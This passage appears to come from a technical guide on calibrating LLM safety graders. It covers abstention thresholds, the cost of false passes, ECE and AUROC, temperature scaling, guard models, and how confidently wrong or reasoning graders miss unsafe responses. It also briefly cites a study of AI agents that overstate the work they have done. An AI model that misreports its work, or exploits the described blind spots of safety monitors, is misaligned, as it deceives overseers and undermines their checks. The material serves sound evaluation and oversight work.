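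An error limit is easy to explain to outsiders, and Badshah and colleagues use one for their grader of factual answers. The user sets a maximum error rate, and their method looks for a threshold that meets it. But the limit applies to the average error rate across all verdicts, so individual verdicts can have a much higher chance of error. Suppose the limit is 1%, and 900 of the responses are flat refusals that the grader gets wrong 0.1% of the time. The pipeline could also issue verdicts on 90 items with a 10% chance of error each and still meet the limit. If the developer added another 900 flat refusals to the test, the pipeline could issue 180 such verdicts.

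A grader can also meet an overall error limit while making errors much more often on unsafe responses than on safe ones. After the developer's pipeline abstains on 100 items, selective risk is 1.3%. Yet 35 of the responses it still judges are unsafe, and the grader passes four of them. Its error rate is therefore 11% on the responses that matter most, compared with 0.9% on the safe ones. Franc and colleagues describe earlier work by Hanczar and Dougherty that sets a separate error limit for each class, which would reveal the problem. Another remedy is to define selective risk as average cost instead of average error.

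A developer that prefers to set an error limit still implicitly sets a cost for each review. Franc and Prusa derive an explicit relation between the limit and that cost in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. If the limit leads the pipeline to issue verdicts on items with an expected cost of up to 5, the developer is acting as if a review costs 5. If a review actually costs 2, the limit is too loose, and reviewing more items would lower the total cost.

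### Which items to review first

When the abstention range contains more items than reviewers can read, the developer should rank them by expected saving:

min(p·C_FP, (1 − p)·C_FF) − C_R

With the developer's costs, reviewing an item at p = 0.06 saves 4, while reviewing one at p = 0.5 saves only 3. The grader is far less certain about the second item, but it can fail that response and risk only a false failure. At p = 0.06 the verdict with the lower expected cost is a pass, which risks an error ten times as costly. The saving is largest at p = 1/11, where it is 7.1. A queue that starts with the least confident verdicts would therefore not start with the items where review saves the most.

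The same holds for the developer's 100 abstained items. Reviewing a doubtful pass saves 6.7 on average, and reviewing a doubtful fail saves 5.1, even though 71% of the 31 doubtful fails are wrong, compared with 9% of the 69 doubtful passes. If the reviewers have time for only 50 items, they should review doubtful passes.

When every review costs the same, subtracting C_R doesn't change the order, but it does determine where reviewers should stop. Once the saving falls below zero, checking a verdict costs more than the errors it would be expected to prevent.

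Agent transcripts can take much longer to review than short answers. If a transcript costs 8 to review, the abstention range shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.20. When reviewers' time is the scarce resource, the developer should rank items by the expected error cost avoided per minute of review. Ten two-minute responses with an expected error cost of 5 each should be reviewed before a 20-minute transcript with an expected error cost of 9, because they take the same 20 minutes and reviewing them avoids an expected cost of 50.

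### Thresholds for imperfect probabilities

All of this assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) points out that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only under that assumption. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, even when all errors cost the same.

The argument for a separate threshold for each class starts with two overlapping classes. Near the boundary, the classifier's estimates are too high for the first class and too low for the second. A single threshold then accepts some predictions of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some predictions of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. With two thresholds, the developer can raise the one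 for the first class and lower the one for the second.

The developer's grader may have this fault. It failed 31 responses with low confidence, and only nine of them (29%) were unsafe. If it gave each of them a probability above 0.5 of being unsafe, those probabilities were too high overall. A fail threshold of 0.80 on the grader's own scale might then allow fail verdicts that are only 60% likely to be right. The developer may need to raise that threshold to, say, 0.95, but can leave the pass threshold alone if the grader's low probabilities are accurate.

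Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold. In a sense this has to be true, since making all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. Whether the improvement is large enough to matter depends on the data. They tested separate thresholds with two classifiers that sorted 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell into five classes, including potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%.

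That result probably overstates the benefit, because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a dataset more closely than one can. The risk of overfitting is greater when a class has few examples, as unsafe responses do in the developer's set. *Naturally Constrained Reject Option Classification* (2025) also evaluates per-class thresholds, using several image collections that include wildlife data in which some classes are rare.

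Separate thresholds can compensate for distorted scores as long as a higher score always means a higher probability that the response is unsafe. If the grader overstates the risk of English responses and understates the risk of Korean ones, a Korean response is more likely to be unsafe than an English one with the same score, and no single pair of thresholds suits both languages.

### Pricing a false pass

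Some organisations can estimate what an error costs them. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation in which a language model labels posts and videos and passes doubtful cases to people. They calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly rate, and the cost of an error as the business lost when customers leave because of it. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. They then trained a second model to predict whether each label was right. On a text dataset labelled by gpt-4o-mini, they report an expected cost of $38 with this second model, compared with $132 for the best simple confidence score and $127 for trusting every label.

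Their formula makes the method look better than it is, because it counts each caught error twice. It leaves the error's cost out of the total, then also subtracts that cost from the cost of the review. The published accuracy scores imply that the pipeline sent 148 items to reviewers, caught 105 of the 150 errors and missed 45. If a missed error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the total is 140. Trusting every label would cost 150, and using the simple confidence score would cost 245. The second model therefore still costs much less than the simple score, but only about 7% less than no review.

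Chow's rule suggests why the saving is so small. For a yes-or-no verdict, review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. Of the 148 labels that went to review, 105 were wrong, so the pipeline could have reversed them all and made only 43 errors, for a cost of 43 instead of 95. (A few labels were "inconclusive" and have no opposite, but Bachar and colleagues put these at under 5% of the data.) A developer should check its review and error costs against the limit on C_R before building a review queue.

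Before release, a developer has no departing customers to count, but it can ask how many responses it would be willing to read to find one more unsafe one. If the answer is 50, a false pass is 50 times as bad as a review, and the lower threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. A similar question gives the upper threshold. If the developer would recheck up to five fails to find one safe response that was wrongly failed, a false failure is five times as bad as a review, and the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. Staff who can't put a price on harm may still be able to answer both questions.

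Costs should vary with the severity of the error, which Bachar and colleagues acknowledge their fixed costs ignore. The developer might assign a cost of 20 to a missed insult and 10,000 to missed help with a biological weapon. The lower thresholds would then be 0.1 and 0.0002. No grader is likely to be accurate enough to apply a threshold of 0.0002, so people should read every response in the biological weapons category.

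The rule also adds up errors as if they were independent, and sometimes they aren't. Missing a 21st example of the same phishing failure does little harm if the engineers already have 20, but missing the only example of a new kind of failure could do a great deal. A false pass affects the release decision only if it helps move the estimated rate across the 6% limit.

The cost assigned to a false pass is partly a guess, so the developer should try other values. Changing it tenfold moves only the lower threshold, because the upper one depends on the costs of a false failure and a review, but the effect on the workload can still be very large. The table applies each cost to the developer's groups of items, using the average probability in each group. It omits the 39 confident fails, which stay at break-even.

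| Cost of a false pass | Abstain between | Items worth reviewing | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 and 0.80 | Doubtful fails | 31 |
| 100 | 0.02 and 0.80 | Doubtful passes and doubtful fails | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 and 0.80 | All passes and doubtful fails | 961 |

At the highest cost for a false pass, 1,000, reviewers have to read almost everything. Only four of the 861 confident passes are unsafe responses, but accepting them would cost 4,000, while reviewing all 861 costs 1,722. A grader that could identify the safest of these passes would reduce the workload, so a high cost for false passes also makes a better grader more valuable.

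A developer can sometimes choose between review policies without knowing what a false pass costs. If a false pass costs X, issuing a verdict on every item costs 10X + 300, and reviewing the 100 items the grader is least confident about costs 4X + 280. Reviewing those 100 is cheaper whatever X is, so the developer needs to estimate X only to decide whether to review more or fewer.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models that choose the better of two answers. It sets the cost of a wrong choice at 1 and the cost of an abstention at c, then compares two settings over every c from 0 to 1. When the model Qwen ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, it made 12.8 percentage points fewer wrong choices than at temperature 1 and abstained 14.7 points more often. Moving from temperature 1 to 0 therefore changed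 the cost by −0.128 + 0.147c, which is a reduction when c is below 0.872. With the limited sample taken into account, however, the data supported a preference for temperature 0 only when c was below 0.165. The developer's own comparison rests on only ten false passes, so its break-even prices are probably at least as uncertain.

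## Checking whether a grader's confidence tracks its errors

The developer's thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80 work only if the grader supplies an accurate probability that each response is unsafe. A real grader supplies a score, and the developer has to compare scores with human labels to learn what probabilities they correspond to. If the scores are too high or too low, the developer can correct them, but no threshold will help if the grader is at least as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

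### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Just before the grader writes its verdict, the developer can read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose "unsafe" has 60%, "safe" has 20% and other tokens share the rest. Developers usually ignore the other tokens and rescale, which gives "unsafe" a token probability of p = 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The grader's confidence in its verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p.

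The alternative is stated confidence, where the developer asks the grader to write a number, such as 8 out of 10, next to its verdict. This works with any model, including those whose companies don't reveal token probabilities. To apply its thresholds, the developer converts the number to a probability that the response is unsafe, so a pass with 97% confidence becomes p = 0.03.

Stated confidence is coarse. On a ten-point scale, only a score of 10 could meet the developer's 98% requirement for a pass. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In question-answering tests reported in *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of 90% or more on 91% of one set of items and 93% of another. A cut-off at 50% therefore did almost nothing to separate better answers from worse ones, but for most models a cut-off between 90% and 95% did separate them. The developer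 should check the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold.

### Measuring calibration and error ranking

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

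AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of error ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

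Two graders that each get eight of ten verdicts right show how far apart these measures can be.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the eight right verdicts | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence in the two wrong verdicts | 80% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error rate after abstaining on two items | 20% on average | 0% |

Grader A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which verdicts to review. This is possible only because all its scores are the same. If perfectly calibrated scores vary, verdicts with higher scores are right more often by definition, so the scores separate errors from correct verdicts at least to some degree. Grader B is badly overconfident, yet abstaining below 97% would remove both of its errors.

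A grader that reported 96% confidence in all 1,000 of the developer's verdicts would have an ECE of zero, because 960 are right. But the developer would have to pick the 100 verdicts at random for review.

A risk–coverage curve shows the effect of abstention more directly. The developer ranks the verdicts by confidence, removes the least confident ones step by step, and plots selective risk at each level of coverage. The curve for the developer's grader starts at 4% at full coverage and falls to 1.3% at 90%. The curve for the grader that always reports 96% confidence would stay at about 4%. Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, called AURC, where lower is better. AURC also depends on accuracy, because a random ranking gives an AURC roughly equal to the grader's overall error rate.

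A low ECE can hide overconfidence in the cases that matter most for abstention. Suppose the developer's grader reports 97% confidence on the 900 easier items and 87% on the 100 hardest. It is right on 98.7% of the easier items and 72% of the hardest, so it overstates its accuracy on the hardest by 15 points. The ECE is still only 0.03, because the easier items make up 90% of the weight and their gap is only 1.7 points. The developer should check the bins around its thresholds, separately for passes and fails, as well as the overall ECE.

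### Graders that err in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* measures all of this for many graders on the same items. It combines seven public benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The items cover general harms, attacks on a model's safeguards, offensive dialogue, toxic statements about groups, immoral actions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each grader either flags an item (a fail) or doesn't (a pass), and *Safety-Flag* records the grader's token probability and its stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10.

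The table gives the results for six general-purpose models, using token probability as the confidence score.

| Model | Safe items failed | Unsafe items passed | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
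| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed 85% of the safe items, including a person's description of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B passed 54% of the unsafe items, including a statement with no slurs that said schools should exclude disabled children.

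These differences matter more than overall accuracy when one kind of error costs more than the other. If the rates carried over to the developer's 1,000 responses, OLMo would make about 93 false failures and 27 false passes. At the developer's costs of 10 per false failure and 100 per false pass, OLMo's errors would cost about 3,600 in total, compared with about 2,200 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8,400 for Llama. If both kinds of error cost 10, OLMo would have the lowest total of the three, at about 1,200.

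*Safety-Flag* also calculates ECE separately for safe and unsafe items. Llama's was 0.030 on unsafe items and 0.730 on safe ones, while OLMo's was 0.310 on unsafe ones and 0.063 on safe ones. OLMo therefore had nearly the lowest overall ECE in the table even though it missed more than half of the harmful content.

These class-conditional figures show the direction of the errors, but they aren't a clean test of calibration. Suppose a grader fails 100 responses with 70% confidence and 70 of them are unsafe. Its confidence is exactly right, yet it is wrong on all 30 safe responses, which gives a gap of 0.70 between confidence and accuracy for that class. The developer also can't sort new items by their true class, but it can sort them by verdict. Checking passes and fails separately shows whether each threshold is in the right place.

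### Correcting overconfidence with temperature scaling

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number T, which the developer fits on labelled items. It converts the probability to odds and raises the odds to the power 1/T:

p′/(1 − p′) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/T)

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. The best T for Gemma-2-9B was about 6.2, which turns a raw probability of 99% into 68%. For the other models, the best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama.

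To test temperature scaling, *Safety-Flag* fitted T on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's fell from 0.198 to 0.035, and Llama's from 0.368 to 0.118, which was still the highest of the six models. This is to be expected of a model that gives nearly every item a failing verdict, because temperature scaling pulls probabilities towards 50% from both sides and can't shift them all towards "safe".

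Temperature scaling doesn't change how verdicts rank by confidence, so it doesn't change the risk–coverage curve either. Probabilities above 50% stay above 50%, so a pipeline that always issues the more likely verdict would issue the same verdicts. The developer's pipeline would behave differently because its thresholds aren't at 50%. It would issue a fail automatically at 99% confidence, but send it to review once that confidence is corrected to 68%.

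Calibration can also change the order of the review queue, because the developer ranks items by expected loss rather than confidence. For a response at p = 0.001 and another at p = 0.97, the better verdict has an expected loss of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively on the raw scale. With T at 6.2, these become 7.5 and 3.6, so the developer should now review the first response before the second. A developer who assigns different losses to the two kinds of error therefore needs calibration to decide what to review first.

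The fitted temperature also depends on the data used to fit it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, fitted T on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. This lowered a guard model's average ECE by at most 3.3 percentage points, and raised the ECE of one guard, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. The much larger gains in *Safety-Flag* came from fitting and testing on the same mixture of items, so the developer should use labelled items that resemble the ones it wants to grade. If the developer can place such items in the prompt, a separate model can learn a correction from the grader's errors on them. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, used this approach to reduce the average ECE of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

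### How much abstention helps

Abstaining on the least confident half of the items reduced every model's error rate in *Safety-Flag*, but by very different proportions. Gemma's fell by about half, from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell by less than a quarter, from 32.2% to 24.7%, although its ECE was lower than Gemma's. A developer who chose between the two on calibration alone would have picked OLMo, whose confidence was less useful for abstention.

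OLMo's scores also weren't comparable across benchmarks. When *Safety-Flag* kept the most confident half of each benchmark, instead of the most confident half overall, OLMo's error rate was 19.3%. The same change made only a one-point difference for Gemma. The developer's grader could have the same fault across types of harm, such as fraud and self-harm.

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six models. Gemma's ECE was 0.105 with stated confidence and 0.168 with token probability, and Llama's was 0.189 and 0.368. But token probability ranked errors better for all six. Gemma's AURC was 0.082 with token probability and 0.097 with stated confidence, and OLMo's was 0.246 and 0.305. Temperature scaling can fix calibration but not ranking, so token probability is the better default where the developer can get it.

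*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to prefer token probability. It measures the share of unsafe items a grader catches when thresholds are set so that it fails no more than 1% of safe items. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, caught 30.6% when it graded without reasoning and the threshold was applied to its token probability, but only 10.0% when the threshold was applied to its stated confidence. On five of the nine test sets, stated confidence caught no unsafe items.

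Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of values that stated confidence takes. Poor overall ranking doesn't explain it, because the two scores put items in a broadly similar order. If a grader gives 100% confidence to an unsafe verdict on about 3% of the safe items, no threshold can bring false failures down to 1% without rejecting every fail. Stated confidence can therefore look adequate on an average measure but be unusable at the threshold the developer needs.

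### Whether the model fixes the error profile

*Safety-Flag* observes that neither calibration nor abstention changes how often a model makes each type of error, and concludes that these rates depend on the choice of model. That is correct if the grader always issues the more likely verdict, but a pipeline with separate thresholds for passes and fails can change the rates considerably.

A fixed cut-off of 50% can be misleading, as it was for ShieldGemma, a family of guard models from Google. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest ShieldGemma model on SafeRLHF, a set of model responses. Its F1 score at the 50% cut-off was only 0.26, but its area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones across all cut-offs, was 0.91. The model could therefore distinguish most unsafe responses from safe ones,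 and a lower cut-off would have caught many more of the unsafe ones.

The effect of changing a grader's threshold depends on how well its scores rank unsafe items above safe ones. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason about safety before giving a verdict. At a 50% threshold, it wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items and caught 76.9% of unsafe ones. When they set the threshold to flag only 1% of safe items, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. A developer can choose any threshold, but catching more unsafe items without flagging more safe ones requires a better score.

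The prompt can change the profile too. When *Safety-Flag* replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama-3.1-8B failed dropped from 97% to 33%. On the set of moral and immoral actions, the share of acceptable actions that OLMo failed rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of immoral actions it passed fell from 80% to 2%. The direction of the errors reversed in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark the paper tested this way. The profile therefore applies to a specific combination of model, prompt and thresholds, and the developer should measure it again if any of them changes.

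### How far the benchmark applies

The general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* are mostly small and old by current standards. The benchmark also includes two newer OpenAI models for reference, but token probabilities aren't available for one of them, gpt-5.4-mini, so it has no ECE or AURC for that model. Its items are single exchanges or short texts in English.

Most of the items also aren't responses from a tested model. Of the seven benchmarks, only BeaverTails consists entirely of requests paired with responses, and four of the six general-purpose models had their highest ECE on it. The averages may therefore make confidence look better calibrated than it would be on the developer's task.

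Some of the measured errors could be faults in the labels. *Safety-Flag* checked the labels by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models' agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. The sample is small, but it suggests that a grader could be confidently right on some Aegis items and still be marked wrong.

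The artificial balance of safe and unsafe items matters most for a developer who wants to reuse the numbers. Suppose a grader is perfectly calibrated on the balanced set and gives an item an 80% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1. In the developer's set, safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 19 to 1. If the items are otherwise of the same kind, the odds fall to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. The same response, scored by the same grader, would then go to review instead of failing automatically.

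The balance of safe and unsafe items also affects comparisons between models. If only 5% of the items were unsafe and the scores within each class stayed the same, Llama's ECE would rise from 0.37 to about 0.69 and OLMo's would drop to 0.08 or less. OLMo would then appear very well calibrated while still passing more than half of the unsafe items.

### Dedicated guard models

*Safety-Flag* tested four guard models, which developers train specifically to label content, on six of its benchmarks, leaving out the one on moral judgement. All four failed fewer safe items than the general-purpose models did on average. Their mean ECE was 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

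However, two of the guards missed many unsafe items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. ShieldGemma also had a worse AURC than the average general-purpose model, 0.174 compared with 0.140. A grader's confidence can't usefully signal errors on harms it was trained to treat as outside its policy.

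An earlier audit by Liu and colleagues had less favourable results. They tested nine guard models on 12 datasets of requests and responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. ECE varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. A high F1 score did not guarantee good calibration, since WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on requests containing attacks with an ECE of 34.9%.

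Liu and colleagues also asked three versions of Llama Guard to grade responses that had been replaced with a single space, which can't be harmful. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% when the request was safe but between 16% and 29% when it was unsafe, so the guards were partly grading the request. This could matter in the developer's evaluation, where every request is harmful. An error like this would show up there as doubtful or false failing grades on plain refusals, and recalibrating on ordinary conversations wouldn't correct it.

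Newer guards are more accurate, but their confidence still doesn't reliably track their errors. Lek and colleagues compared 12 existing guard models with their own, which compares how likely a text is as an example of safe content and as an example of unsafe content. Qwen3Guard separated unsafe from safe items best, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for their model. It also made a larger share of its errors with over 90% confidence, where a confidence threshold is least able to catch them.

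### Overconfidence in larger models

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also increased ECE by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE.

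They also found that models rated an answer more highly when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied the same answer. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they measured confidence. A developer that asks a grader for its verdict and then for its confidence may therefore get an inflated score. Presenting the verdict as somebody else's is an alternative that is easy to test. In these experiments, stated percentages were much worse calibrated than token probabilities, the reverse of the result in *Safety-Flag*. This may be because the models had to rate every answer option, including the wrong ones. Still, the developer shouldn't assume that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

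Larger models are better calibrated as judges, though mainly because they make fewer mistakes. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to pick the correct answer from each of 350 pairs and state their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% for GPT-4o, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 77%. If all of their calibration error was overconfidence, both stated about 89% confidence on average, so DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated because it was more accurate.

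A similar pattern appears outside grading. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence and were right about 10% of the time.

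If graders follow this pattern, their overconfidence on hard cases will not show in a safety evaluation's overall average. Most of the developer's 1,000 responses are probably clear refusals, on which a grader may be slightly underconfident. In the average, that underconfidence can offset serious overconfidence on the few dozen hard cases, so the developer should label extra hard cases and measure the grader's calibration on them separately.

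Frontier models vary widely in how well their confidence tracks their errors. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and calculated each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and random guessing at 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Some questions couldn't be answered without having seen a particular object or place, so the scores don't transfer directly to safety grading. But they show that a developer can't infer calibration from a model's age or maker, and all 15 models already have successors that need their own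 tests.

### Graders that reason before the verdict

Many graders now write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This usually makes them more accurate, but it can make the token probability a less useful measure of confidence. The fine-tuned Llama grader that Chegini and colleagues tested caught 13.8% of unsafe items at the strict threshold when it reasoned first and 40.0% when it gave its verdict directly. At those rates, it would catch about seven of the developer's 50 unsafe responses if it reasoned first and 20 if it didn't, with no more than nine false failures either way.

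This happened because reasoning pushed nearly all the scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one harmless request, it rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average probability across the false failures also climbed steadily towards certainty. By the end, the grader has already generated an argument for one verdict, so the probability of the verdict token may measure only how well the verdict matches that argument.

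*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a guard model's internal activations to estimate the probability of harm. The estimate was about the same, 0.67, near the beginning of the reasoning and at the verdict, which suggests that the model had settled on its verdict before it wrote the reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the rising probabilities that Chegini and colleagues saw, although they averaged only over false failures and used the model's output rather than its activations. In the activation study, generating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed only 5.08% of verdicts. Agreement between repeated runs of such a grader is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

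Reasoning seems to help stated confidence more. Using stated confidence at the strict threshold, QwQ-32B caught 15.5% of unsafe items with reasoning and 10.0% without it, both below the 30.6% it caught using token probability without reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally better calibrated than others. In the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

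More reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that models became more overconfident as they reasoned longer, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning didn't improve accuracy. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort.

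A grader's AURC can also improve entirely because the grader becomes more accurate. *Safety-Flag* includes a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, which had an error rate of 18.5%, compared with 46.4% without that training, and an AURC of 0.121, compared with 0.300. For both versions, AURC was about 65% of the error rate, which is the AURC expected from a random ranking, so by this measure the reasoning version was no better at ranking its errors last. The developer would have far fewer errors to find with the reasoning version, but its confidence would be about as poor a guide to where they were.

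## Building a better confidence signal

Token probability and stated confidence both come from a single call to the grader. If neither separates errors from correct verdicts well enough, the developer can use extra calls or human labels to build a better score. Temperature scaling corrects much of the calibration error with very little effort, so the extra calls or labels are worthwhile mainly if they help the score rank wrong verdicts below correct ones.

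### Repeated sampling

The developer can run the grader several times on the same response, at a temperature above zero so that the output can vary, and use the share of runs that agree with the majority as the confidence score. If the grader passes a response in eight of ten runs, the confidence score is 80%, and computing it takes ten calls.

When a grader gives its verdict directly, repeated sampling adds little to the token probability the developer already has. At temperature 1, a grader with a token probability of 0.3 for "unsafe" will return "unsafe" in about 30% of runs, so the runs only roughly estimate that probability. The estimate is also too coarse for a low threshold, because with fewer than 50 runs, even one "unsafe" verdict puts the share of "unsafe" verdicts above the developer's pass threshold of 0.02. Repeated sampling is more useful when the provider hides token probabilities,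 or when the grader reasons first and different runs can follow different arguments.

Some graders almost always repeat their verdict when they grade the same run again, though. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overstate the work they have done, used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade 774 agent runs eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases (91.1%). That makes the verdicts easy to reproduce, but a confidence score based on agreement is 100% for all 705, so the developer can't use it to tell which of them are more likely to be wrong.

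A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, with 50 samples for each question in each run. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on a science question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall, but its samples agreed less often, and when they reached that level of agreement, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

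Rewording the question between runs is a stricter test, because an answer that depends on the wording should change. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions altered in ways such as paraphrasing, translation and shuffling the answer options. Each kind of change took three extra calls per question, plus the work of writing and checking the new versions. Even so, 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and for most of those, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

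A filter at 0.8 would have kept 89.7% of the answers and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, catching 40% of the errors. The developer's pipeline also abstains on about a tenth of its items, but it catches 28 of 40 errors, or 70%. If it caught only 40%, the developer would be left with 24 wrong verdicts instead of 12.

Both of these studies used question answering. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) applies paraphrases and translations to safety grading, using six models and about 350 prompts in six languages. Because it has no human reference labels, it can measure how often a grader changes its verdict but not whether the unstable verdicts are the wrong ones.

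### An explicit "cannot judge" option

Adding an "abstain" label to the grader's instructions requires no extra calls, but graders may rarely use it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine language models to label answers from five models, each of which had answered 3,800 German medical questions. The graders had to mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it confidently.

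The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers. The two models that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained, although they disagreed with the physicians' consensus on 12.2% and 15.5% of answers in a core set of 200 questions. The two weakest models abstained most, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

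The prompt may partly explain this. It told each model that it was a medically knowledgeable person and should abstain only if it lacked medical expertise, so abstaining meant contradicting the assigned role. A safety developer could instead tell the grader to abstain under a condition it can check, such as "the transcript does not show whether the agent deleted the files". A higher abstention rate wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, since graders might abstain on answers they would have judged correctly. Philipp and colleagues didn't test for this.

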